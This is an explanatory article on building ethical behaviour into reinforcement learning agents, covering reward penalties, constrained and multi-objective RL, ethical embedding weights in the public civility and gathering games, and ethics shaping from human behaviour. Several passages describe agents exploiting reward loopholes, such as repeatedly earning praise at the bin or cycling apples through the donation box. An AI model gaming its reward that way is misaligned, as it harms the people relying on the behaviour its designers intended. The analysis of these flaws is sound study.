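# Ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

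## How ethics can enter a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment, which is usually simulated. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward. The method has produced programs that play computer games at human level, and it suits tasks that involve a series of decisions.

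Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and other machines. A reinforcement learning agent pursues whatever its reward measures, so an agent rewarded for delivering parcels will not learn to avoid running people over unless hitting someone lowers its reward. A researcher who wants more ethical behaviour has to write down what counts as ethical (the ethics specification), incorporate it into the agent or its training, and build a simulated world in which ethical and unethical conduct can be distinguished.

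### The decision process and the learner

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This restriction matters for ethics because a promise the agent made ten steps ago has no bearing on the process unless the state records it.

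A policy, written π, assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. One complete run from start to end is an episode, and the discounted sum of its rewards is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which with discounting becomes the policy that maximises

J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ).

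A hypothetical delivery robot can take a parcel from a junction to a customer's door by two routes. The street takes two moves, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The courtyard takes one move and gives the reward of 10 immediately, so its return is 10, but the robot knocks somebody down in one crossing out of five. Because the task reward doesn't account for injuries, the policy that maximises return is to cross the courtyard every time.

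The robot does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, which Watkins published in 1989, keeps a table of guesses at the Q-values of the best policy and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

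Here α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the robot's table holds 4 for "street" at the junction and 8 for the best action at the next corner, and α is 0.5. The robot takes the street and receives 0. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 3.2 higher than the old one. Adding half of that difference to the old entry gives 4 + 1.6 = 5.6. Further runs move the entry towards its true value of 9. The robot also has to try the courtyard to learn its value, so some of the harm can happen during training.

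Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values, because a table would be far too large for a game like chess. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once.

### Where the ethics can go

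The reward is the obvious place to add ethics, and the one researchers change most often in the literature surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024). If the designer adds a penalty p for each injury, the courtyard is worth 10 − 0.2p. At a penalty of 4, it is worth 9.2 and the robot still crosses it. At any penalty above 5, the robot takes the street, so its behaviour depends on the penalty the designer picks.

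Inverse reinforcement learning gets the reward from people's behaviour instead. Given demonstrations from an expert policy π_E, the algorithm looks for a reward function R under which the expert does at least as well as anyone else:

J_R(π_E) ≥ J_R(π) for every policy π.

If human couriers always take the street instead of cutting through a courtyard, an algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour can infer a penalty for entering the courtyard, and a robot trained on that penalty will take the street too. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The couriers might be avoiding the courtyard out of concern for bystanders, or just as plausibly because they dislike cobblestones. A robot that learned only to avoid cobblestones would stay out of this courtyard but cut through one with a smooth floor, even if bystanders were there.

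A designer can also keep the two considerations separate. In multi-objective reinforcement learning the reward is a vector (r₁, …, r_m), and each policy has an expected return for each component. The street scores (9, 0) on delivery and injury, and the courtyard scores (10, −0.2). *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) recommends this form because it shows trade-offs that a single number would hide. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. Neither route dominates here, so the robot needs a rule to choose between them. "Fewest injuries first, then fastest delivery" sends it down the street. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) favours the separation because what is best for the agent can differ from what is morally best, and because a distinct moral reward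 gives the word "moral" something to refer to.

Constrained reinforcement learning turns the harm into a cost with a ceiling. The agent solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected cost of violations and d is the limit. Let each injury cost 1 and set d at 0.05 per episode. One might expect the robot to take the street. In fact its best policy is to cross the courtyard in a quarter of its runs, which uses up the allowance exactly (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05) and raises the return from 9 to 9.25. The average stays within the limit while one run in twenty ends with somebody on the ground, a gap between averages and single episodes that *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) also found in trained agents.

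A filter on actions is blunter. Software between the policy and the world removes the courtyard from the robot's available moves, so the robot takes the street both during and after training, even when the courtyard is empty. If the person who wrote the filter forgot to exclude the cycle path, the robot can still use it.

The next option is to change the objective that the learner optimises and leave the reward alone. Ghasemi and Crowley describe affinity-based reinforcement learning, which maximises expected return minus λL. Here L is the mean squared distance between the agent's action probabilities and those of a model policy that the designer considers virtuous. Suppose the model policy crosses the courtyard 5 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the robot's best policy crosses in 55 per cent of its runs, and with λ = 10, in 10 per cent. The calculation doesn't include injuries, so whether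 the robot acquires a good habit depends on the model policy.

Finally, the designer can change the environment instead of the agent. If customers refuse the parcel whenever the robot has hurt someone on the way, the courtyard yields a reward of 10 in only four runs out of five, an expected return of 8. The robot then takes the street simply because it gives more reward. If the customers stop refusing, a robot that is still learning will gradually return to the courtyard. The environment also matters for testing. If the courtyard were slower than the street, every robot would take the street, and the experiment could not show which robots were designed to avoid harm.

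### Theories of ethics and directions of design

To decide what the specification should contain, experimenters mostly borrow from three families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge an act by the value of its outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, that value is the sum of the benefits and harms to everyone affected. A consequentialist would weigh the injuries the robot causes against the benefits of faster deliveries.

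Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it complies with a duty or rule. If there is a duty not to endanger bystanders for the sake of speed, the robot breaks it on every crossing, including the four out of five in which nobody gets hurt.

Virtue ethics starts with character, meaning dispositions such as honesty, fairness and temperance that people acquire through practice and that often lie at a mean between two extremes. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the robot is careful, and whether it stays careful when the reward changes.

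Ghasemi and Crowley match duties with constraints, filters and runtime monitoring; consequences with reward design and inverse reinforcement learning; and virtues with stable dispositions of the policy. The match is loose, because a duty can also take the form of a reward, such as a penalty for entering the courtyard whether or not anyone is injured. Knoks and Slavkovik point out a deeper mismatch, which is that good and bad come in degrees, as rewards do, but right and wrong do not. They read a moral reward as an amount of goodness and suggest that an action counts as right when it belongs to the policy with the highest moral return. An action can therefore be right even if its immediate reward is bad, which some defenders of strict duties would reject.

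Designs in machine ethics also differ in where the machine's standards come from, a distinction associated with Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach. A top-down designer turns a theory or a list of rules into code, while a bottom-up designer lets the system learn its standards from examples, feedback or experience. Hybrid designs do some of each. Reinforcement learning with a hand-written penalty is already a hybrid, because the designer sets the standard and the agent learns how to meet it. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the bottom-up end, because the agent learns the standard as well, from examples.

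### The proposal of Abel, MacGlashan and Littman

In an early and much-cited paper, *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argued that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent, including one that does not yet know what is ethical.

Briggs and Scheutz had designed a robot that checks an order against a list of logical conditions, including whether obeying would violate a norm, and refuses if a condition fails. Abel and colleagues objected that a robot with such fixed rules cannot reason about anything its programmers left out, learn a new norm, or act sensibly when unsure about one. They were less critical of MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that learns from example cases which duty outweighs which, but people still had to supply the duties.

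Abel and colleagues propose a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as an alternative. The agent in a POMDP cannot see the true state, so the model adds a set of observations to the MDP, along with a function that gives the probability of each, and the agent acts on its belief about the state. Abel and colleagues make the "true" ethical utility function part of the hidden state. An action then has value both for its reward and for what the agent learns from it. This design also solves a problem that Stuart Armstrong had found in agents that maximise a probability-weighted mixture of candidate utility functions. Such an agent may avoid new information because it can foresee that the information would change the mixture. In the POMDP, new information changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding it.

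Their first example was Armstrong's puzzle, Cake or Death. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical, without penalty. Baking at once has an expected utility of 0.5, and killing at once has 1.5. The agent asks first because asking and then doing the ethical act has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

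In Abel and colleagues' second example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route through the fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the long route loses the object with probability 0.05. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5. Without a fire, the short route is best, with a value of 10. With a fire, Abel and colleagues give the long route a value of 5.7 whatever the person prefers, and the short route a value of 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot does. They conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, but their figures support this only for some starting beliefs. If the robot considers the two preferences equally likely, asking has a value of 5.6 even without discounting, slightly less than taking the long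 route without asking. Asking is better than the long route only if the robot puts the probability that the object matters more above 0.625.

Abel and colleagues also claimed that an agent of this kind would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it avoids gathering information in ways that lower utility. That holds only if the agent already expects the experiments to lower utility, and somebody has to give it that expectation. Somebody also has to supply the list of candidate utility functions, which Abel and colleagues call a critical component of the model. They hoped to fill the list using inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and instructions in ordinary language. They objected to rules because people must supply the content in advance, and a weaker form of that objection applies to their own proposal.

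Computation is a further obstacle. No algorithm can find the optimal policy for every infinite-horizon POMDP, and finite-horizon POMDPs are intractable in general, so Abel and colleagues called for approximations with guaranteed error bounds. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adds that worst-case results alone do not determine whether the framework is workable, because the difficulty also depends on the task's number of states and actions and the feedback the environment provides.

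Knoks and Slavkovik grant that moral terms have a clear meaning in Abel and colleagues' POMDP because it includes a true ethical utility function. But they point out that, read literally, the model makes killing three people the morally best action in the state where killing is ethical. They allow that the example may be a joke, but it shows the limit of the proposal. The POMDP specifies how an agent can act well when it is uncertain about an ethical standard, but the agent has to get that standard from the companion who answers its question. Abel and colleagues listed the choice of companion as an open problem. One person could teach the agent and take responsibility for what it does, or the agent could learn many people's preferences and maximise some combination of them.

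## Weighted ethical rewards in the public civility game

A designer who adds an ethical reward to a task reward must decide how much weight to give it. Below some threshold, the ethical reward has no effect, as with the delivery robot's injury penalty. Designers had mostly looked for this threshold by trial and error. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate it and proved that, under certain conditions, every optimal policy is ethical when the weight is above the threshold.

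### Two agents and a piece of rubbish

Their example is the public civility game, in which two agents cross a small grid towards separate destinations, as people might walk to work. Rubbish blocks the agent on the left. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if it lands where that agent is, or take it to a bin, which is slower but hurts nobody.

Only the left agent learns, while the right agent follows a fixed rule. The task reward is 20 for reaching the destination and −1 at every other step, so the left agent earns more reward by arriving sooner. It is also meant to learn civility, a moral value the researchers specified.

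### From a moral value to a reward

The first of the two steps in the group's method, reward specification, turns a moral value into numbers. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a pair (N, E). N is a finite set of norms, each of which obliges, permits or forbids an action. E scores actions from −1 for strongly blameworthy to 1 for strongly praiseworthy. To keep E consistent with N, forbidden actions must score below 0 and obligatory actions must score at least 0.

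The second part is there because norms set only a minimum. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, as charity often does. Under a list of norms, such an act is merely permitted, the same as an act that does no good.

For civility, N contains one norm, which forbids hitting the other agent with rubbish. E gives 1 to using the bin and −1 to hitting the other agent. Throwing the rubbish where nobody is standing breaks no norm and earns no praise. Each part then becomes a reward:

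R_N(s, a) = −(number of norms that action a violates in state s)

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a)).

Failing to perform an obligatory action also counts as a violation. Because the second formula takes a maximum, an action that is blameworthy but permitted receives no penalty. The ethical reward is the sum R_N + R_E, so hitting the other agent gives −1 and using the bin gives 1. The 2021 version of the game used −10 and 10.

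Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues preferred to write the value down because an agent that learns from people may pick up their habits, good or bad. They left open which moral theory a designer should choose and excluded genuine dilemmas by requiring that the norms never contradict one another.

### Which policies count as ethical

Let V₀, V_N and V_E be the expected discounted sums of the task reward, the norm penalties and the praise. A policy is ethical if it never incurs a norm penalty and collects as much praise as any policy can. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies. In the game, an agent following such a policy takes the rubbish to the bin and otherwise reaches the destination as fast as possible.

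Under this demanding definition, an agent that throws the rubbish into an empty space does not have an ethical policy, even though it has done nothing forbidden. The definition in effect requires supererogatory acts, which are supposed to be optional. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that it may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary to prove their guarantee.

### Finding the weight

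The second step, ethical embedding, combines the rewards into one, R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where R₀ is the task reward and w is the ethical weight. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can then train the agent. The designer needs a w at which every optimal policy is also ethical-optimal.

Write M for a policy's total ethical value, V_N + V_E, and mark the values of the ethical-optimal policy with a star. It beats a rival policy when

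V₀* + wM* > V₀ + wM, which for an unethical rival means w > (V₀ − V₀*) / (M* − M).

The numerator is the task value the agent gives up by being ethical, and the denominator is the ethical value it gains. The weight must exceed this ratio for every unethical policy. The core of the proof that a suitable weight exists is that a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest and any weight above it works.

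There are usually far too many policies to compare one by one, so the algorithm computes the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. On a graph that plots each policy's task value against its ethical value, these policies lie on the outer edge of the points. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues simplified the last step by comparing only the two points on the hull with the most ethical value.

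In the 2021 game, the part of the hull that matters contains three policies.

| Policy | Task value V₀ | Norm penalties V_N | Praise V_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

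The regimented policy overtakes the unethical one when the weight w exceeds (4.67 − 2.27) / 10 = 0.24, and the ethical policy overtakes the regimented one when w exceeds (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar therefore set w to 0.71. A designer who cared only about the norm could choose a weight between 0.24 and 0.7.

The task values fit the discount factor of 0.7 used in the 2022 paper. An agent that takes three steps at −1 and then receives the prize of 20 has a return of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67. With four steps at −1 the return is 2.27, and with five it is 0.59. Obeying the norm therefore delays the agent by one step, and using the bin delays it by two. The praise of 10 arrives four steps after the start, so its discounted value is 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4.

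In the 2022 version, the right agent has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start, and the ethical rewards are 1 instead of 10. The regimented policy has a task value of 1.43 and an ethical value of 0.12, while the ethical policy has values of 0.59 and 0.24. The threshold is therefore (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. The regimented policy's values are halfway between those for using the bin and those for throwing the rubbish harmlessly aside, which suggests that this agent uses the bin only when the other agent is in the way.

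Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained an agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations. It learned to take the rubbish to the bin, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Their description of this run gives a weight of 0.71 and an ethical value of 2.4, but these belong to the larger rewards of 2021. Their worked example for the smaller rewards gives a weight of 7.1 and an ethical value of 0.24. This matters for replication, because with rewards of 1 and a weight of 0.71, the best policy is still to throw the rubbish at the other agent.

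### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that an ethical policy exists, in line with the philosophical principle that "ought" implies "can". This means that a single policy can avoid every violation of the norms and also collect the maximum praise.

In a hypothetical version of the game, the way to the bin leads past the other agent, and the rubbish hits that agent in one run out of ten. With the 2021 rewards, going to the bin has an expected penalty of 1 and praise of 2.4, for a total of 1.4, while leaving the bin alone has a total of 0. No policy achieves both zero penalties and maximum praise, so the guarantee no longer applies. Raising the weight then makes the behaviour worse, because if the task values stay the same, the agent starts going to the bin, and sometimes hitting the other agent, once the weight exceeds 1.68 / 1.4 = 1.2. The group had separated norms from praise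 partly so that an agent could not accumulate praiseworthy acts while ignoring its duties. But once the designer adds the two together with the same weight, only the assumption that an ethical policy exists rules this out.

The ethical rewards also have to be specified correctly. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, warn that if a malicious designer supplies the wrong ethical rewards, agents will maximise them as if they were right. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application. Honest mistakes can cause similar harm. If the agent in the civility game could take the rubbish out of the bin and put it back, it could earn the praise repeatedly. The theorem would still hold, but the "ethical-optimal" policy would be to stay at the bin.

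Finally, the agent has to reach an optimal policy, which Q-learning does in a small finite environment if it explores for long enough. Choosing the smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. At a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy is worth 2.294 and the regimented one 2.27, so a learner whose estimates are off by about 1 per cent could settle on the wrong one. In this game the likely mistake is mild, because throwing the rubbish at the other agent is worth much less, at −2.43. A larger weight would widen the margin, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the minimum because an excessive weight can interfere with learning and make agents disregard their own task.

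The right weight also depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. With the step counts worked out above, the threshold between the regimented and ethical policies is 2.1 − 2γ, which is 0.7 for a discount factor of 0.7 but 1.1 for a discount factor of 0.5. An agent with the lower discount factor, trained in an environment designed for the higher one, would obey the norm and ignore the bin. One of the method's main advantages is that the designer does not need to control how other people train their agents, but the designer still needs to know what discount factors those agents use.

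### Limits of linear weights

A linear weighting of task and ethical rewards can select only policies on the convex hull, which excludes some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies have task and ethical values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None Pareto-dominates another, and a designer might well prefer the third. With equal weights of 1, however, the third scores 8 and the others score 10. Unequal weights favour one of the other two, so no linear weighting selects the third.

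Ethical-optimal policies avoid this problem because they have the highest possible ethical value, so they always lie at the end of the hull. The method therefore suits requirements that the agent must meet in full, such as a rule that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it. It is less suited to a designer who wants a moderate ethical gain for a moderate loss on the agent's other objectives. The weights also apply to averages over many episodes, so objectives that are evaluated separately for each episode, like those tested in the survival game Craftax, need a different method.

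### Several agents and a donation box

With several learners, the best policy for one agent can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looked for a weight at which ethical behaviour is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each agent whatever the others do.

They tested this in the Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents collect apples on a three-by-four grid, and each needs 10 apples to survive. Apples grow in three of the cells, and each of these cells, when empty, has a 5 per cent chance of producing a new apple at each step. If both agents step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. A donation box holds 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version, and either agent can add to it or take from it.

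The task reward is 1 for each apple gathered, −1 for each step spent with fewer than 10 apples, and −1 for giving an apple away. The moral value is beneficence. An agent receives a penalty of 1 for taking from the box when it already has at least 10 apples, and a reward of 0.7 for donating when it has more than 10 and the box isn't full.

To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first computed an ethical policy for each agent by putting the ethical reward strictly ahead of the task reward. They then fixed one agent's ethical policy, solved the single-agent problem for the other, and repeated this with the roles reversed. With a box of 5, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6, so both received 2.6. After training the agents with Q-learning, they ran each pair 50 times for 400 steps.

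| Donation box | Ethical weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, more efficient agent | Apples left in box | Runs in which both survived | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | none | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

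The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 when both agents have the same number of apples to 1 when one has them all. The ethical reward changed the outcome, since both agents survived in every run and the more efficient one shared its surplus. But the smallest box was enough for survival. The extra equality with the largest box came partly from leaving apples unused, since the agents ended with 27 between them, compared with 43 when they had only the task reward.

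The guarantee for several agents needs two further assumptions. Each agent must have an ethical policy that is best whatever the others do, and the weight calculation works only if some of the agents can meet the ethical objective without the others. For instance, one person can rescue a drowning child from a pond even if everyone else walks past. No general test for the first assumption exists yet, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argued for it informally in this game.

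The rules of the game create a difficulty for their argument. An agent with a surplus can take an apple from a full box, at a penalty of 1, and then donate it again for 0.7. Maximising praise alone would mean repeating this forever, but avoiding violations would mean never doing it, so strictly speaking no policy does both. With these numbers, the agent loses more than it gains from each cycle. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would lead to the same behaviour. At 2.34, however, the praise from each cycle exceeds the penalty, and with a large enough weight an agent would gain by moving apples in and out of the box.

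They also tried agents that learn from the two rewards separately and rank them. When the agents ranked the ethical reward first, both survived, although the more efficient one collected about five fewer apples than with the weighted reward. When they ranked the reward for their own task first, only the more efficient agent survived. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that the designer should build the priority into the environment, because an agent's owner might choose the wrong ranking. This protects against careless owners, but it protects against selfish owners only if they cannot edit the reward.

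### Larger environments and more than one value

Computing the convex hull takes most of the algorithm's time. For a hull of n policies, the algorithm takes on the order of n log n times as long as value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. In the gathering game, finding each weight took one hour on a 12-core machine and training the agents took 24 hours. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already simplified the game to 18,432 states, partly by recording only whether an agent had no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus.

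Real environments are far larger, and agents observe only part of them. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with deep reinforcement learning. The algorithm first trains a reference policy that gives the ethical objective absolute priority. It then searches for roughly the smallest weight at which agents trained on the combined reward behave as ethically as the reference policy, and builds the final environment with that weight.

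Mayoral-Macau reports that this approach can match the exact method in the small gathering game. He also describes promising results for five agents with partial views on a map of the original size, but gives no figures. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed the idea into a full algorithm in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025) and *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*. The approximation weakens the guarantee. If training fails to discover a profitable unethical policy, the search can settle on too small a weight, and a better learner may later find that policy.

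The experiments so far dealt with one moral value at a time. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values in order of priority. In its example, an autonomous vehicle learned different behaviour depending on the order of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own task) and comfort.

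An invented example shows why the order matters and why the weights become harder to find. Suppose that a car approaching a crossing has three policies:

| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Slow down early | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The car should slow down early if safety comes first and comfort second, brake hard if safety comes first and achievement second, and drive on if achievement comes first. If achievement has a weight of 1, safety a weight of s and comfort a weight of c, slowing down early beats braking hard when 8c + 4 > 2c + 6, so c must exceed 1/3. It beats driving on when 10s + 8c + 4 > 6s + 9c + 9, which means s > (c + 5) / 4. With c = 1, the safety weight must exceed 1.5, and with c = 3 it must exceed 2.

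The designer cannot set the weights one at a time because each rival policy adds an inequality that can involve all of them. Linear programming is a standard way to solve such a system of inequalities. The 2026 algorithm combines it with multi-objective reinforcement learning to turn a ranking of values into incentives, much as the MoralityGym benchmark uses priority weights for ranked norms.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also used a synthetic environment to measure how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases. This matters because each new value adds another weight to find and usually adds policies to the convex hull. A policy that is mediocre on safety and achievement may be the best available for some combination of weights once comfort is added as a value, and the algorithm must then include it.

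## Rewards learned from human behaviour in driving and delivery tasks

The public civility game has one moral value, which its designers wrote by hand. But a supermarket robot would need rewards for assisting lost children, reporting wet floors and many other small acts, and its designer would probably forget some. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) proposes that the designer write only the task reward and derive the ethical part from records of human behaviour.

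This approach to learning rewards from human behaviour assumes that most people behave ethically in ordinary circumstances, whatever they are trying to do. The records of their behaviour therefore don't have to show anyone doing the agent's task. For a robot that buys groceries, records of people strolling through a shopping district would be enough, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would need demonstrations of the shopping itself.

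### How ethics shaping works

The records are pairs of a state and the action somebody took there. From them Wu and Lin estimate a human policy P_H. If people took action a in state s on n(a) occasions, their formula amounts to

P_H(a | s) ∝ ( C / (1 − C) )^n(a),

where C is the designer's confidence in each observation. Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so each extra observation multiplies an action's odds by 19.

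The method then compares P_H with the agent's current policy, P_Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart they are in a given state:

D = Σ P_Q(a | s) ln( P_Q(a | s) / P_H(a | s) ),

with the sum running over the actions. It is zero when the policies agree. The agent receives the task reward plus an extra reward H:

H(s, a) = −c_n D, if P_Q(a | s) > P_H(a | s) and P_H(a | s) < τ_n

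H(s, a) = +c_p D, if P_Q(a | s) < P_H(a | s) and P_H(a | s) > τ_p

H(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

The first line penalises an action that people almost never take and the agent favours more than they do. The second rewards an action that people nearly always take and the agent neglects. The threshold τ_n is close to 0 and τ_p is high. The constants c_n and c_p set the strength of the penalty and the reward.

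Suppose a car approaches a wounded cat in its lane. Five recorded drivers were once in the same state: three steered left, two steered right and none drove on. The human policy is then about 0.95 for left, 0.05 for right and 0.00014 for straight on. The agent, which earns 0.5 for driving straight, does so with probability 0.8 and steers each way with probability 0.1. That gives

D = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.00014) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 6.8.

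With τ_n = 0.1, τ_p = 0.9 and both strengths at 1, the reward is now 0.5 − 6.8 = −6.3 for driving straight and 6.8 for steering left, as intended. But the reward for steering right is −6.8, although two drivers in five did it and it spares the cat. This is because the formula for P_H turns a majority of one driver into near-certainty, and D describes the whole state, so every penalised action in that state gets the same penalty. The penalty on steering right does disappear once the agent chooses it less than 5 per cent of the time. D also shrinks as the agent becomes more like the drivers, so c_n must be large enough for the remaining penalty to outweigh the 0.5 for driving straight.

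### An errand and two drives

Wu and Lin trained agents with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the next action the agent actually takes. In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, with a reward of 20 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward does not depend on either outcome, and 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum 18 steps, so an agent trained without reward shaping has no incentive to choose a harmless one.

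With shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies, comforted more crying ones, and learned the errand about as fast. It comforted more babies than the people in the data because they only reacted to a crying baby on a neighbouring square, while the robot learned to plan a route past several.

In the driving tasks, a fast car moves among slower ones, losing 20 for a collision and gaining 0.5 for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, wounded cats lie in some lanes. Shaping clearly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant difference in collisions or task reward. Driving and Rescuing replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia, whom the car picks up by driving through their position. The shaped agent rescued many more people, with about as many collisions and a slightly lower task reward. The agent learned from the data alone that driving through an occupied position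 was wrong in the first task and right in the second.

However, Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour with programs rather than collecting data from people. In Grab a Milk, the programs walked at random but avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95. The ethics specification was therefore a short list of hand-written rules. The experiments show that an agent can recover such rules from behaviour, but they do not test the assumption that ordinary behaviour is ethical. In Driving and Avoiding, the drivers were programmed to put sparing a cat ahead of avoiding a collision with another car, which many people would consider the wrong priority.

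### MORAL and demonstrators who disagree

Ethics shaping merges everybody's behaviour into a single policy, so it cannot represent two groups with different priorities. Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning (MORAL; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) instead learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then weights them according to one person's preferences.

The first stage of MORAL uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other learns to distinguish the imitation from the real demonstrations, and it provides the reward function. MORAL divides each reward by the return its own imitator achieves, which keeps rewards with large numerical values from dominating the others. The designer can also add a hand-written task reward.

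The second stage begins with all non-negative weightings, up to a maximum length of 1, equally likely. The agent trains with PPO on the average weighting for a while. The program then shows the person two of the agent's runs and asks which is better. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward vectors of the two runs, the model assumes that a person with weights w prefers A with probability

exp(w · r(A)) / ( exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B)) ).

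Bayes' rule turns the answer into new probabilities for the weightings, training resumes on the new average, and the cycle repeats. The program looks for pairs of runs where either answer would rule out many weightings.

In a simple example, only two weightings of helping and cleaning are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Run A scores (3, 1) and run B scores (1, 3). Someone with the first weighting values A at 2.6 and B at 1.4, so they choose B with probability 0.23, while someone with the second chooses B with probability 0.77. If the person chooses B, the probability that they have the second weighting rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and the average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.34, 0.66).

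Peschl and colleagues first tested a single norm in Emergency, where an agent on a six-by-six grid has 75 steps to use a fire extinguisher and escort six lost people. The task reward covers only the extinguisher, and the method learned the value of saving people from 50 demonstrations. A simulated judge then compared runs, preferring the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. An agent that learned one reward from 1,000 comparisons saved nearly as many people, 5.62, but scored only 12.3 on the fire. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this second agent was at a disadvantage because it had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

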